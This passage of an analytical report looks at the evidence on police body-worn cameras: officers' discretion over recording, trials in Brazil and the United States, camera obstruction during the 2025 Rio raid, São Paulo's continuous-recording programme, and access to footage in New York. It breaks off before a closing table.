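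Other trials suggest that cameras don't always cause de-policing. In Santa Catarina, patrols with cameras did as much work on their own initiative as patrols without them. Ariel and colleagues describe an experiment in Mesa, Arizona, in which officers with cameras made fewer arrests and stop-and-searches but issued more citations and started more encounters. De-policing is probably most likely where officers have a lot to fear from video and can easily avoid the encounters that would produce it, as was the case for Rocinha's foot patrols.

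### Which officers leave the camera off

Letting officers choose when to record does more damage if the officers who most need watching record least. If every officer instead forgot to record half the time, the missing footage would be a random half.

Magaloni and colleagues matched officers' survey answers to their camera logs and found that officers who said they had injured someone recorded less than their colleagues. Officers who reported a lot of abuse from residents recorded more, apparently because they saw the camera as protection. Those who said supervisors checked their camera use also recorded more.

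The finding about violent officers is the most worrying and the least certain. Only about 4% of the matched responses, or about 15 at most, came from officers who reported injuring anyone, and the analysis used fewer. These officers were also harder to match to their logs, so the sample may have missed some of the officers most relevant to the finding.

Even a modest difference of this kind would weaken deterrence. Suppose a department records 50% of its encounters, but the few officers responsible for most of the abuse record only 20% of theirs. The chance that a camera records a typical act of abuse would be much closer to 20% than to 50%. A chief who looks only at the department's average would overestimate how much protection the cameras provide.

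Managers in Rocinha tried several ways to increase recording. At the start, officers switched on about 40% of the cameras at least once per shift. In May the high command published an order on how to penalise officers who failed to record logged incidents. Camera use rose that month but then fell to less than 5% in August, because local supervisors did not report officers who disobeyed. In surveys, 80% of officers said they knew about the penalties, but only 9% had received a warning.

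From August, the researchers gave officers printed reports of their own camera use, and superiors called in some of the worst performers to explain themselves. Camera use recovered to only around 10%. All three local commanders during the trial thought cameras would stop officers from doing their jobs, so their subordinates had little reason to think anyone nearby wanted the footage.

The researchers had also tried to remove officers' choice by randomly assigning some units to an "always-on" rule, which required officers to record the entire shift. The researchers expected this rule to be harder to evade than one about individual encounters, but officers disliked it and did not comply, so the researchers dropped it in July. Until then, units under the rule showed no statistically significant fall in activity, but there were too few shifts to conclude much. Officers could still choose when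 to record because they controlled the switch. São Paulo's military police later adopted cameras that record continuously without the officer starting them.

### What recording itself does

Comparing recorded encounters with unrecorded ones isn't enough to estimate the effect of recording, as distinct from the effect of being assigned a camera, because officers choose which encounters to record. An officer who expects to make an arrest may switch on the camera to gather evidence. Arrests will then be more common in recorded encounters even if recording has no effect on them.

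Huff, Katz and Hedberg (2020), in *A randomized controlled trial of the impact of body-worn camera activation*, tackled this problem with 436 officers in Phoenix. They used an instrumental variable analysis, which takes advantage of the fact that chance decided who received a camera. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect of recording = (difference in outcomes between groups) / (difference in recording between groups)

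For example, if the share of incidents with an arrest were 1 percentage point higher among officers with cameras, and the share recorded were 25 percentage points higher, the estimated effect of recording would be 1/0.25, or 4 percentage points. This method works only if receiving a camera changes outcomes solely by increasing recording. That condition clearly did not hold in Rocinha, where officers avoided encounters whether or not they recorded. The same calculation there would wrongly attribute the effect of having to wear a camera to recording.

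The assumption looks more reasonable in Phoenix, where Huff and colleagues found that assigning an officer a camera was unrelated to arrests or complaints. But incidents in which officers activated their cameras were more likely to involve arrests and force, and less likely to have been started by the officers or to lead to complaints.

These results fit two explanations. A running camera may make officers follow the rules more formally, so they arrest people they would otherwise have let go, and some of those arrests lead to struggles. Or officers may record when they expect trouble and leave the camera off when they expect a complaint. The statistical method should rule out the second explanation if its assumption holds, but even a small direct effect of wearing a camera would distort the estimates. Huff and colleagues recommend that departments enforce their activation rules, which would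 also make future studies easier to interpret.

The increase in force with activation resembles the 71% rise at Ariel's sites, but Huff and colleagues looked at individual incidents in which the camera was running, while Ariel and colleagues compared whole shifts. The similarity is therefore weaker confirmation than it first appears.

### Can a visible camera make things worse?

If switching on a camera can provoke people, making the camera more obvious might too. This could explain why, in the Miami Beach trial by Assaraf and colleagues, units with yellow warning stickers on their cameras used force more often, especially in encounters that officers had started.

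Someone an officer stops without warning may see a conspicuous camera as a threat, while someone who called for help may not mind it. But the stickers were on the camera from the start of the encounter, so using them tests whether a conspicuous camera causes trouble, which is slightly different from testing whether switching one on partway through does.

Assaraf, Mouro and colleagues (2026), in *Body-worn camera footage analysis of use-of-force encounters*, then examined all 48 recorded encounters that involved force to see whether officers with stickers had treated people less fairly. They looked for four elements of what criminologists call procedural justice: neutrality, respect, trustworthy motives and giving people a chance to speak. Officers applied procedural justice in about 53% of the cases, with no significant difference between the groups. However, officers with stickers had more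 opportunities to use it and did not take them. The researchers think these missed opportunities help explain the extra force.

All 48 encounters ended in force. Officers may have missed just as many opportunities in encounters that ended peacefully, in which case the missed opportunities would not explain the use of force. A better test would include a sample of peaceful encounters, preferably rated by people who could not tell which cameras had stickers.

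Ariel and colleagues recommend that officers leave cameras on for the whole shift and tell people about them. Force was lower at the strict sites, where officers had to record and announce that they were recording. The Miami Beach trial did not test spoken warnings, but its results make it harder to know which requirement was responsible for the lower force.

### Taking the switch away

Departments don't have to rely on officers to start their cameras. Where officers widely disobey the rules, Magaloni and colleagues suggest activating the cameras remotely from the police station. A sensor can also start the recording when an officer draws a weapon.

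*Hands Off* (Moreno, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton University, studied police departments that adopted one such sensor, the Signal Sidearm, at different times. Using difference-in-differences, Moreno estimated that the sensors cut use of force by 36% to 44%, while conventional cameras had no significant effect. Arrests did not change, so officers do not seem to have reduced force by avoiding work.

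If this finding is right, it is the best evidence that cameras fail because officers can choose when to record. It comes from many departments and does not depend on sorting them by how well their officers behaved. Its estimate is also very close to the 37% estimated for the strict sites in Ariel's trials.

However, the effect seems too large to come from the device alone. Departments with the sensors uploaded 52% to 95% more videos per encounter. Officers draw weapons in only a small share of encounters, so a sensor triggered by a drawn weapon should add far fewer videos. The departments may have tightened their recording policies or bought other automatic triggers at the same time. A department that pays to remove its officers' discretion has probably decided to take force more seriously, and it might have reduced force anyway. The sensor also starts recording only after the encounter has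 become dangerous. It could deter an officer from drawing a weapon, but it is less clear why it would prevent a punch.

A department could settle much of this with a randomised trial in which every officer has the same camera and policy, but only some cameras, chosen at random, start automatically.

### The Rio raid of October 2025

On October 28, 2025, about 2,500 police officers raided two groups of favelas in Rio de Janeiro, Complexo do Alemão and Complexo da Penha, to arrest suspected members of a drug gang. The raid killed 122 people, including five police officers, and was the deadliest one-day police operation on record in Brazil. The Supreme Court had ordered Rio's police to wear body cameras, but according to Human Rights Watch's *Rio Police Undermine Public Safety* (2025), fewer than 23% of the officers on the raid wore them.

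Human Rights Watch later obtained 4,400 hours of the footage. *A Strategy of Death* (2026), its report, says that none of it shows a killing. Most officers had no camera, and some cameras had little battery left when the operation began. That could explain why many deaths went unrecorded, but it is surprising that all of them did. If the deaths came from only 20 separate shootings, each with an independent 23% chance of being on camera, the chance of missing all 20 would be 0.77²⁰, or about 0.5%. Either the officers who did the killing were much less likely than others to wear cameras, or they prevented their cameras from capturing the killings.

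There is strong evidence that some officers did the latter. Watching the footage without a break would have taken one person about six months, so the investigators trained AI models to search it for covered lenses. That search missed an officer who picked the lock of a house, took off his camera and left it filming an unchanging scene for over an hour. The investigators then trained another model to look for scenes that stayed the same for long periods. Human Rights Watch's *Inteligência artificial a serviço dos direitos humanos* (2026) puts the total at more than 250 cases of obstruction. Its *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) describes these as consistently happening during arrests and shootouts, or while officers entered homes.

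State prosecutors reached a similar conclusion from a smaller sample. They examined cameras used by 51 members of BOPE, an elite unit that had formed what police called a "wall" at the top of the hills while other officers drove gang members towards it. Correio do Povo's *Operação Contenção* reports that 17% removed their cameras, and Bahia Notícias' *Megaoperação do Rio* reports signs of deliberate obstruction by another 7.8%. Together, that is about 13 officers. Even if the others recorded properly, a few gaps at the right moments are enough to hide a killing.

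Officers have faced some consequences. In March 2026, after a different raid in Rio killed eight people, police commanders moved four officers to desk jobs over "improper use" of their cameras (Associated Press, *Rio police pull 4 officers from street duty*, 2026). By October, prosecutors had charged 17 officers over the 2025 raid, and a court had accepted charges that included blocking cameras (Melo, *Invasão de casas e câmeras bloqueadas*, 2026).

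The cameras did capture some crimes. Just over a month after the raid, prosecutors used the footage to charge six officers with embezzlement and aggravated theft, according to *Prosecutor's Office reports irregularities in police operation in Rio* (Carvalho, 2025).

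## Constant recording in São Paulo and what followed when oversight weakened

Despite their name, São Paulo's military police are the state's ordinary uniformed force, with about 80,000 officers who patrol the streets and answer emergency calls. Police in the state killed 867 people in 2019, compared with 1,116 in the whole United States. From 2021 the force equipped entire units with cameras that recorded for the whole shift, which took away most of the officers' choice about recording. Killings fell steeply, then rose again after a change of government, although the cameras were still running.

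### The Olho Vivo programme

The force began studying cameras in 2014, but outside pressure sped up their adoption, according to Bueno and Edler's *Nota técnica sobre o uso de câmeras corporais nas operações*. In May 2019 state prosecutors sued São Paulo over police killings and demanded cameras among other remedies. That December, nine young people died in a crush when police moved in on a street party in Paraisópolis, a favela. Governor João Doria announced the camera programme, Olho Vivo, in July 2020. The main roll-out started in June 2021, and the force eventually had 10,125 cameras.

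These cameras filmed the whole shift, and officers could not switch them off. By default, they recorded lower-quality video without sound. Officers were supposed to press a button at each incident to add sound and improve the picture, so they still had some discretion over what was recorded.

Fagundes, Monteiro and colleagues stress in *Body-Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence* (2025) that the force also required supervisors to review their subordinates' footage regularly. São Paulo thus raised two of the probabilities that deterrence depends on: the chance that a camera records misconduct and the chance that someone able to act sees it. At the same time, according to Bueno and Edler, the police set up a commission to examine risky conduct, bought stun weapons and put more pressure on middle managers to reduce the use of force.

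### Comparing precincts as the cameras arrived

Because of those other measures, the overall fall in killings is a poor guide to the cameras' effect. Bueno and Edler cite figures showing that killings by on-duty officers fell by 76.2% between 2019 and 2022 in battalions with cameras, and by 33.3% in the others. If killings in the camera battalions would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as in the rest, the cameras reduced them by 64% (1 − 0.238/0.667).

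Fagundes and colleagues made a more careful version of this comparison in the São Paulo metropolitan area. Cameras reached 39 police precincts in June 2021, 30 in February 2022 and 46 in April 2022. The remaining 37 had none until August 2022, so they served as the comparison group. This is a natural experiment, in which an administrative timetable partly substitutes for random assignment. Everyone on street duty in a precinct received a camera at once, which largely avoided the mixed patrols that complicated the trials in Washington and Santa Catarina.

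The basic model is:

killings = β × cameras + precinct effect + period effect + chance

The precinct effect accounts for lasting differences between areas, and the period effect accounts for anything that affected the whole region at the same time, such as the pandemic. β then measures the change associated with cameras. The researchers counted deaths using official crime statistics based on the records of the Civil Police, a separate force that investigates crimes. The results therefore depend less on officers reporting their own use of force than those of the earlier trials did.

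Precincts with cameras had 0.200 fewer killings per two-month period, a fall of 51.8% from the average of 0.386 before the cameras. If cameras had the same effect everywhere in the area, they would prevent about 183 deaths a year.

The estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error is 0.099, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of less than 2% to the complete elimination of killings. Precincts adopted cameras at different times, so ordinary difference-in-differences sometimes compares precincts that are getting cameras with precincts that already have them. This can distort the result if the effect changes over time. The researchers' preferred method avoids this problem but uses less of the data, which is partly why the estimate is so imprecise. The ordinary method gives a 41% fall, with an interval from 17% to 65%.

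When the researchers counted deaths every month instead of every two months, their preferred estimate shrank from 51.8% to 36% and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the extra noise in monthly counts, which is reasonable, but both counts cover the same deaths, so the exact figure of 51.8% deserves little weight.

The finding about race needs similar caution. Killings of Black people fell by 71.8%, and Fagundes and colleagues write that this accounts for the entire reduction. Killings of white people fell by an estimated 25%, but that estimate is consistent with anything from no killings at all to an increase of more than half. The researchers have good evidence that fewer Black people died, but much weaker evidence that cameras did nothing for white people, who had made up a minority of the victims.

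### Would the precincts have moved together anyway?

Like the Chicago study of complaints, this comparison assumes parallel trends, which does not require the two groups of precincts to start at the same level. Headquarters deliberately sent cameras first to violent areas, where killings in the year before the roll-out were about 60% more common than in the comparison precincts.

This creates a risk of regression to the mean. If headquarters had picked precincts because they had just had an unusually bad few months, killings there would probably have fallen even without cameras. Fagundes and colleagues point out that headquarters published the list about eight months before the cameras arrived, so a spike just before the cameras arrived could not have influenced the selection.

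They also looked for diverging trends in the months before each start date. The estimates were noisy but suggested that killings in the camera precincts had been rising slightly relative to the others. The researchers argue that this would make cameras look less effective than they were. That is right if the rise would have continued, but if it would have faded without cameras, they would look more effective than they were.

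Officers with cameras might also have pushed confrontations over the border into precincts without them. To test this, the researchers dropped incidents near the borders. They describe the results as stable, but when they exclude everything within 500 metres, the fall shrinks from 52% to 38% and is no longer statistically significant. Some displacement is possible, though most of the effect remains.

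Every precinct that received cameras was also required to review footage, so the study estimates the combined effect of cameras and supervision. None of these checks can separate the two.

### Did officers avoid trouble?

Police can also kill fewer people by doing less police work, and the foot patrols in Rocinha appear to have done less of every kind when they wore cameras. Fagundes and colleagues found no sign that officers in São Paulo did less. Officers in camera precincts logged 12.6% more incidents. Arrests, which the Civil Police count, did not change, and the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about 9%.

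The officers' logs are less reassuring than the arrests, because cameras can change what officers write down. Domestic violence cases almost doubled in the military police's records but rose by only 5% in the Civil Police's. Most of the military police's increase probably consists of cases that officers used to leave out.

Tavares, Cabral and Ferrari Marcolino (2024), in *Câmeras nos Uniformes Reduzem Mortes Decorrentes de Intervenção Policial?*, compared 15 battalions that received cameras in June 2021 with 15 that did not, over the six months before and after. Killings by police fell by 73%. Gun seizures did not change significantly in ordinary territorial battalions. But in the special-action battalions, which commanders send on riskier operations, seizures fell by 85%, from about eleven guns a month per battalion to fewer than two.

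Tavares and colleagues treat gun seizures as a measure of how often officers enter dangerous situations, and they attribute about 29% of the overall fall in killings to officers entering fewer of them. The fall in killings could also partly explain the fall in seizures, since police often seize the guns of people they shoot, but nine fewer guns a month is probably too many for that to be the main explanation. Fagundes and colleagues could easily have missed this change in officers' behavior because they compared areas, and special-action battalions work wherever commanders send them.

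The retreat might have been beneficial if it meant fewer raids that end in gunfights, but it would have been harmful if officers left armed robbers alone. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### A similar pattern in the United States

Police killings are too rare in most American departments for researchers to learn much about them by studying one department. *Facilitating police reform* (Kim, 2025) therefore combined data from 593 agencies that adopted cameras at different times. Killings fell in places where they had been common and in agencies with stricter rules on when officers must record. Elsewhere they did not change measurably, and neither arrests nor crime changed significantly overall.

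The size of the American effect is unsettled. Fagundes and colleagues cite a version of Kim's study in which killings fell by 22% overall, which was not statistically significant, and by a statistically significant 38% where police had used more force beforehand. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are body cameras effective for constraining police after all?* (2020) had put the nationwide fall at 43%. Because the overall estimate roughly halved between drafts, the pattern of larger falls where police had used more force is more useful than any of the percentages.

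That pattern matches São Paulo, where killings fell by 68% in precincts with a violent record and barely changed in the rest. It also fits the lower use of force at the sites in Ariel's trials where officers had to keep recording. But American agencies chose their own activation rules, and a chief who writes a strict rule may well be strict about the use of force too. São Paulo's precincts are easier to compare because they all belonged to one police force and followed the same rules.

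### Killings rise again

Tarcísio de Freitas became governor in January 2023. The second edition of Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública's *As câmeras corporais na Polícia Militar do Estado de São Paulo*, by a research organisation that tracks policing in Brazil, gives the number of people killed by on-duty military police each year. Brasil de Fato, a news site, published separate figures for the first 18 battalions to receive cameras:

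| Year | Whole force | First 18 camera battalions | Rest of the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 716 | – | – |
| 2020 | 659 | 266 | 393 |
| 2021 | 430 | 119 | 311 |
| 2022 | 256 | 45 | 211 |
| 2023 | 353 | 84 | 269 |
| 2024 | 649 | – | – |

The last column is calculated by subtraction, so it is accurate only if both sources counted deaths in the same way. It also includes many battalions that received cameras later, since 62 of the force's 135 battalions had joined the programme by the end of 2022, according to the first edition from Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública (2023).

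The Fórum reports that killings fell by 60.7% from 2020 to 2022, although its own counts give a fall of 61.2%. Killings then rose by 153.5% over the next two years, almost returning to their 2020 level.

In 2023 killings by the first 18 battalions to get cameras rose 87%, compared with 27% in the rest of the force, but from a very low base. Those battalions still killed 68% fewer people than in 2020, so they had kept most of their improvement. By 2024 that was no longer true of at least one of them, Rota, an elite battalion that had worn cameras since June 2021. It killed 55 people that year, more than all 18 battalions together had killed in 2022. Five of the ten deadliest battalions in 2024 had cameras.

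### What changed after 2022

The new government was openly sceptical of cameras. Freitas questioned whether they made citizens safer, and security secretary Guilherme Derrite argued that they inhibited police work. According to *Relatório das atividades* (2024), Derrite also advocated looser supervision of the police. Bueno and Edler calculate that the state spent about R$96 million of the R$152 million budgeted for the programme in 2023. The full budget would have paid for nearly 16,000 cameras, but the number stayed at around 10,000.

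Officers also faced less risk of discipline. The Fórum reports that three kinds of proceedings against officers fell by 12% to 49% from 2022 to 2024, and that military police inquiries were at their lowest number in eight years. With two and a half times as many killings to examine, a force that kept its old standards should have opened more cases. No comparable count shows how often supervisors reviewed footage, so it isn't clear whether they stopped reviewing it or reviewed it and didn't act.

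Some of the deadliest operations took place where few officers had cameras. After a gunman killed a Rota officer on the coast in July 2023, police launched Operation Escudo and killed 28 people in 40 days. They killed 56 more in a second wave of operations that ran until April 2024. In five coastal cities, on-duty officers killed 72 people in the first quarter of 2024, up from 11 a year earlier. When journalists asked about a complaint to the United Nations over these deaths, Freitas said that critics could go to the UN or the Justice League and that he did not care.

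The state argued that it could not quickly provide cameras to the officers it sent to the coast. Bueno and Edler find this unconvincing, since some coastal units already used cameras and one of the operations lasted more than three months. The coast also accounts for only part of the rise in deaths. Even that extraordinary quarter had about 60 more deaths than the same months of 2022, while the state's annual total rose by 393.

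Officers who did wear cameras could still obstruct them. The state's Public Defender's Office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, reviewed footage from 100 cases in the second half of 2024. In 36, the officer had not pressed the button that starts the sound. In 68, something had hindered the recording or its release, most often because officers had taken the camera off or blocked its view. Defenders request footage when they suspect a problem, so these rates will be higher than in ordinary police work. Still, the cases show that officers can avoid being filmed even when they cannot switch the camera off. The Rio raid of 2025 showed the same thing on a larger scale.

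### The dispute over the switch

In May 2024 the state invited bids for 12,000 new cameras that would not record continuously. An officer or the control centre would start them, or they would start automatically when they detected a gunshot, a sudden movement or a nearby incident. Each recording would include the 90 seconds before activation. The state mainly cited the cost of storing hours of routine footage, although Bueno and Edler put the whole programme at 0.7% of the force's spending in 2022. Civil society groups objected in NEV-USP's *Entidades da sociedade civil manifestam preocupação com o edital da PMESP* (2024) that the change would weaken a programme that had worked.

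The plan's triggers resembled the automatic sensors that Moreno studied in American departments, and the plan might have been a fair compromise if they had worked. By December, Motorola, which had won the contract, was still studying whether gunshot detection was feasible. The state had also replaced the location trigger with a Bluetooth signal that would start nearby cameras only after one officer had started theirs, so the signal would not start any cameras at an incident where no officer wanted a recording.

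The question reached Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF) through a case about the coastal operations. A judge had ordered cameras for all such operations, but the president of the state court had suspended the order, citing the expense. Luís Roberto Barroso, then president of the STF, declined to restore it in December 2023 and twice accepted the state's promises during 2024. In December 2024, in *Suspensão de Liminar 1.696*, he concluded that the state had not satisfactorily kept those promises.

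Barroso ordered the state to:

- make military police wear cameras in all police operations, and allocate the remaining cameras according to the risk of killings;
- publish which battalions have cameras;
- restore the number of cameras from 9,500 to at least 10,125;
- keep continuous recording until evidence shows that the new activation methods work;
- disclose how it disciplines officers who break the camera rules, with statistics.

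To meet the fourth condition, the state would need an independent technical audit and then a field pilot that left the existing cameras in place.

Killings more than doubled under continuous recording, so the proposed switch cannot explain the rise. The state signed the contract in September 2024 and did not plan to start using the new cameras until mid-December, when nearly all of that year's deaths had already happened.

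Police killings have stayed high. *Polícia de São Paulo mata uma pessoa a cada 12 horas* (Andrade, 2026) reports a count by the newspaper Folha in which police killed one person every 12 hours and 13 minutes between January 2023 and August 2026, or about 717 people a year. In 2022 they killed one person every 20 hours and 48 minutes, or about 421 a year. These figures are higher than the Fórum's because they include killings by the Civil Police and off-duty officers. We cannot tell from an average over almost four years whether killings fell after Barroso's orders.

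### Weaker oversight or a different kind of policing?

A rival explanation is that the new government wanted more aggressive policing and got it, with or without cameras. Luís Flávio Sapori, a public security specialist, told Folha that the government had abandoned the previous policy of containing police violence and returned to the idea of a war on criminals. Samira Bueno, director of the Fórum, told Brasil de Fato that killings had risen in battalions with and without cameras, and concluded that the technology needs other controls alongside it.

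The state denies that its leadership is responsible. In a July 2026 reply about killings in Piracicaba, the Secretaria de Segurança Pública do Estado de São Paulo (2026) said deaths resulted from people resisting the police. It said they were unrelated to changes of command because officers follow the same protocols everywhere. In response to Folha's count, the government said it prioritises proportionate force, investigates deaths and plans to buy another 6,000 stun weapons. A riot police commander had earlier defended the government's position in Velho General's *Uso de câmeras corporais pela Polícia Militar de São Paulo* (2025), arguing that international research on cameras was inconclusive.

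The commander is right about the international average, but there is evidence from São Paulo's own programme, which was much stricter than most. The claim about resistance has some support, because the number of officers killed on duty rose from 6 in 2022 to 14 in 2024. But on-duty officers killed 2.3 people per 1,000 arrests in 2022 and 5.3 in 2024. For resistance alone to explain this, suspects would have had to become more than twice as dangerous in two years. Bueno and Edler argue that the operations themselves added to the danger, and that each officer's death set off a wave of killings.

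Both main explanations are probably partly true, but the annual figures don't show how much each contributed to the increase. A governor who encourages confrontation and a supervisor who stops penalising unjustified shootings both make killings more likely. In São Paulo, these changes happened at the same time, along with budget cuts and operations by units without cameras.

The earlier fall in killings is better evidence of cause than the later rise because the cameras arrived in different places at different times. For more than a year, precincts with and without cameras had the same governor, the same commanders and the same pandemic, so none of these can easily explain why killings fell further in precincts with cameras. The change of government in January 2023 affected every battalion at once, which left no comparison group for the rise. The rise does show that continuous recording is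 not enough to keep killings low regardless of what else a government does. Researchers could have learned how much supervision mattered if the state had relaxed it in some battalions before others.

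## Who can see the footage and whether anyone acts on it

São Paulo's police required supervisors to review footage regularly. In the United States, police departments usually decide who watches their footage and when. They have physical and legal custody of it, including the power to delete, withhold or release it. Recorded misconduct can therefore lead to a penalty only after several decisions by the officer's own employer.

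New York City's record of those decisions is unusually detailed because a federal court monitor, city auditors and a civilian complaint board all publish figures on them. In 2013 the federal judge Shira Scheindlin ruled that the stop-and-frisk practices of the city's police department (the NYPD) were unconstitutional, and ordered the department to try cameras. She hoped that complaints would no longer come down to one person's word against another's. A decade later, she told ProPublica, a news organisation investigating police footage, that the department should not be the sole custodian of its own video.

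### Storage and internal review

A recording is useful only if somebody can find it. When first introduced, the NYPD's cameras did not record GPS location, and the department did not catalogue footage systematically, so an investigator without an officer's name or badge number could struggle to find a video.

City auditors looked for body camera footage of 911 dispatches, according to the NYC Comptroller's *NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage* (2025). The NYPD could not find 4,319 of the expected videos, or 36%. In 1,436 of the 7,797 videos it did have, officers had started recording late or stopped early. Only about half of the expected videos were therefore available and complete. A video may be missing because the officer never recorded it or because the department cannot match it to the call.

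After that, the first person likely to notice misconduct is a supervisor. NYPD rules tell sergeants to choose five of their officers' videos at random each month and fill in a worksheet. For a sergeant with ten officers who each record 665 videos a year, the average in the Washington trial, that is less than 1% of the month's videos. The department could not produce the worksheets for 87 of the 165 months that auditors asked about, so even this small check may often not happen.

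Watching more footage achieves little if supervisors approve whatever they see. In 2023, ProPublica reports, the court monitor examined a sample of stop-and-frisk encounters that supervisors had reviewed on video and judged proper in every case. The monitor watched the same footage and found 37% of the stops unconstitutional. Reasonable disagreement about whether an officer had enough grounds for a stop doesn't explain this gap alone, because supervisors would then have rejected at least a few stops. In this sample, the chance that a supervisor who saw an unconstitutional stop would act on it was close to zero.

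Minneapolis had a similar problem. In 2017, cameras recorded the police officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on a handcuffed woman's neck for nearly five minutes and, three months later, on a 14-year-old boy's neck for 15 minutes. Supervisors had access to both recordings and cleared Chauvin, who murdered George Floyd in much the same way in 2020.

Some departments have reviewed footage more seriously. In New Orleans, which was under federal oversight, the police hired four auditors to check that officers used their cameras and that supervisors flagged bad conduct. Use of force and complaints fell, and the department partly credited this scrutiny. But federal oversight tends to bring many reforms at once, so the auditors' contribution is hard to judge.

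Internal review also lasts only as long as the department's leaders want it. Jeff Schlanger, a deputy commissioner in New York until 2021, set up meetings where senior officials went through footage with each of the city's 77 precincts every six months. The department quietly ended them in 2022 but has since returned to something similar. According to the NYPD Monitor (2026), police managers reviewed many videos from southern Brooklyn before a meeting in December 2024 and found poor performance on several measures.

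### Officers who watch first

Officers under investigation often see the footage before giving a statement, which makes it possible to fit the statement to the video. The NYPD's 2017 policy, for example, let officers facing a complaint watch the video first.

There is a reasonable argument for letting officers watch the footage before they write their reports. Memories of a violent encounter are unreliable, and an honest officer who gets a detail wrong can look like a liar. *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports* (Anderson, Jones and Strange, 2025) points out that some officers want to watch first because they fear such inconsistencies. But inconsistencies are also evidence, and an officer who has watched the footage knows which moments the camera missed.

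Body cameras can miss decisive moments. In September 2017, in the first killing that NYPD body cameras recorded, officers shot Miguel Richards, who was standing in a dark bedroom holding a small knife and seemed to be in a mental health crisis. One officer said Richards had been raising an arm. The footage is too grainy and shaky to show this, and the officer's own arm blocked the camera that probably had the best view. Investigators had to rely heavily on the officers' memories, which are better evidence if the officers don't yet know what the video leaves unclear. A department could take one statement before an officer watches the footage and another afterwards, and keep both, which would give it most of the benefit of each approach.

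### What the public gets to see

ProPublica examined 101 killings by police that took place across the country in June 2022, long enough ago for most investigations to have finished. It confirmed that body camera footage existed for 79 of them. More than a year after the killings, footage from 33 of those 79 cases (42%) was public. Some of it may have come from victims' families, so the share that police released themselves could be lower.

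Reporters then requested the other 46. They got a refusal or no answer in 26 cases and free footage in six. In the remaining 14, the police offered to sell the footage, at prices from $19 to nearly $16,000. About two-thirds of the recordings were therefore obtainable, but often only by someone who knew to ask and could pay. A single month is a small sample, although it involved 131 agencies in 34 states.

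Much depends on local law. These were some of the rules in 2023:

| Place | Rule on releasing footage |
|---|---|
| Seattle | Department policy calls for release within 72 hours of a critical incident |
| Akron, Ohio | City law requires release within a week |
| California | State law requires release within 45 days |
| Kansas | Confidential by default, but families can view it within 20 days of asking |
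| Pennsylvania | People must ask in person or by certified mail within 60 days, and police can withhold evidence |
| North Carolina | Public release requires a court order |
| South Carolina | Not a public record, so police can choose whether to release it |

South Carolina was the first state to require body cameras. Its police killed at least 19 people from January to early December 2023 and released footage of three of the killings.

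A promise to release footage may mean little if nobody enforces it. In 2020 the NYPD said it would publish video of critical incidents within 30 days. Of the 380 such incidents over the next three years, the department released video of 64 and met its deadline for two. In March 2026 it made the same 30-day deadline a formal requirement (Cumming and Hernandez, 2026, *NYPD body-worn camera footage policy standardized, must be released within 30 days*). The rule applies when an officer shoots and injures a civilian, or uses force that causes serious injury or death.

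Departments can also choose which parts of a recording to publish. The NYPD's compilation of the Richards shooting ended as the officers fired. Lawyers sued for the rest and won in 2019. The withheld footage showed officers turning the dying man over so roughly that his head audibly hit the floor. More than three minutes passed before anyone gave him first aid.

Members of the public who want a particular video have to request it under the state's Freedom of Information Law. The NYC Comptroller's auditors found that the department took longer than the standard 25 business days to answer 85% of 5,427 requests, and that it took 133 business days on average. People who appealed won in 344 of 355 cases. People with good cases are probably more likely to appeal, but a 97% success rate still suggests that the department refuses many requests it should grant.

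### How the complaint board gets its footage

Footage can lead to a penalty without being made public. New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB), a city agency independent of the police, investigates complaints against officers and recommends discipline. But it has to ask the NYPD for the footage. Requests used to go through a liaison unit and then the department's lawyers, and investigators had to agree not to pursue any unrelated misconduct they noticed while watching.

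Requesting footage from the NYPD worked badly in the early years. The share of requests that the department left unfulfilled rose from 14% to 95% between the first and second quarters of 2019, according to the Brooklyn Eagle (2019). At least 18 times that year, the department said footage did not exist when it did. The average reply time rose from 33 business days in the first half of 2020 to 79 in the third quarter, according to the website Sourced.

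Delay can rule out discipline, because state law generally requires proceedings to start within 18 months of an incident. In April 2019 an officer shot and killed Kawaski Trawick in the Bronx, 112 seconds after arriving at Trawick's apartment. The board did not get the full video until January 2021, after the 18 months had passed. In 2023 a police disciplinary judge expressed "serious doubts" about the officer's decisions but recommended no punishment, because the board had filed its charges too late.

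Access has since become much faster. Replies sped up at the end of 2020, and in December 2023 the department agreed to send footage within 90 days of a request. The board makes more than 2,000 requests a year, and CCRB's *Executive Director's Monthly Report* (2026) lists only 137 as outstanding at the end of June 2026. Twenty-six of them (19%) had been waiting at least 90 days. That percentage overstates how often the department is late, because slow requests stay on the list longer and are therefore more likely to appear in a snapshot.

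It is less clear how much the faster replies improved investigations. Sourced reports that in 2020 the board collected footage for 38% of the complaints it closed, only two percentage points more than in 2019. But replies were slow for most of 2020, so that year is a poor test. By 2025 the board had footage for 93% of the complaints it fully investigated, according to CCRB's *Annual Report 2025*. That figure is not comparable with the 38%, which covers all closed complaints, because the board closes most complaints without a full investigation.

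### The fight over direct access

New York City's Civilian Complaint Review Board wants to search the footage itself, as oversight agencies in Chicago, Denver, Seattle and Washington can. The New York City Department of Investigation (2021) also recommended this. The board's executive director made the case to the City Council, mainly on grounds of independence, in *Testimony of the Civilian Complaint Review Board* (Darche, 2025). Darche argued that as long as the police review the raw footage and decide what matches a request, they are taking part in an investigation of themselves, even if they act in good faith.

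In December 2025 the Council passed a bill to give designated board staff direct access to footage. Mayor Eric Adams vetoed it on his last day in office. Hell Gate's *Menin Won't Seek Override of Adams's NYPD Accountability and Housing Vetoes* (2026) reports that the Council's new speaker, Julie Menin, did not seek to override the veto, although the bill had passed with enough votes for an override. The largest police union had said the bill would encourage "fishing expeditions".

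New York's figures can't show how much direct access would help, because the board has never had it. Direct access should make it harder for the department to wrongly say that footage does not exist. It would probably save less time than it would have in 2020, because most of the waiting now happens at other stages. At the end of June 2026, 1,838 of the board's 3,210 open cases were waiting for board members to review them. Four of the board's 15 seats were empty earlier that year, according to Bolts' *The NYPD Has Final Say on Civilian Oversight*. The board told the Council that it closed about 1,390 complaints in 2025 without investigating them because it lacked the money (CCRB 2026).

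### Findings with and without video

Footage clearly helps the board to reach conclusions. The first three rows below come from a report by CCRB (2020) and the last from Darche's testimony:

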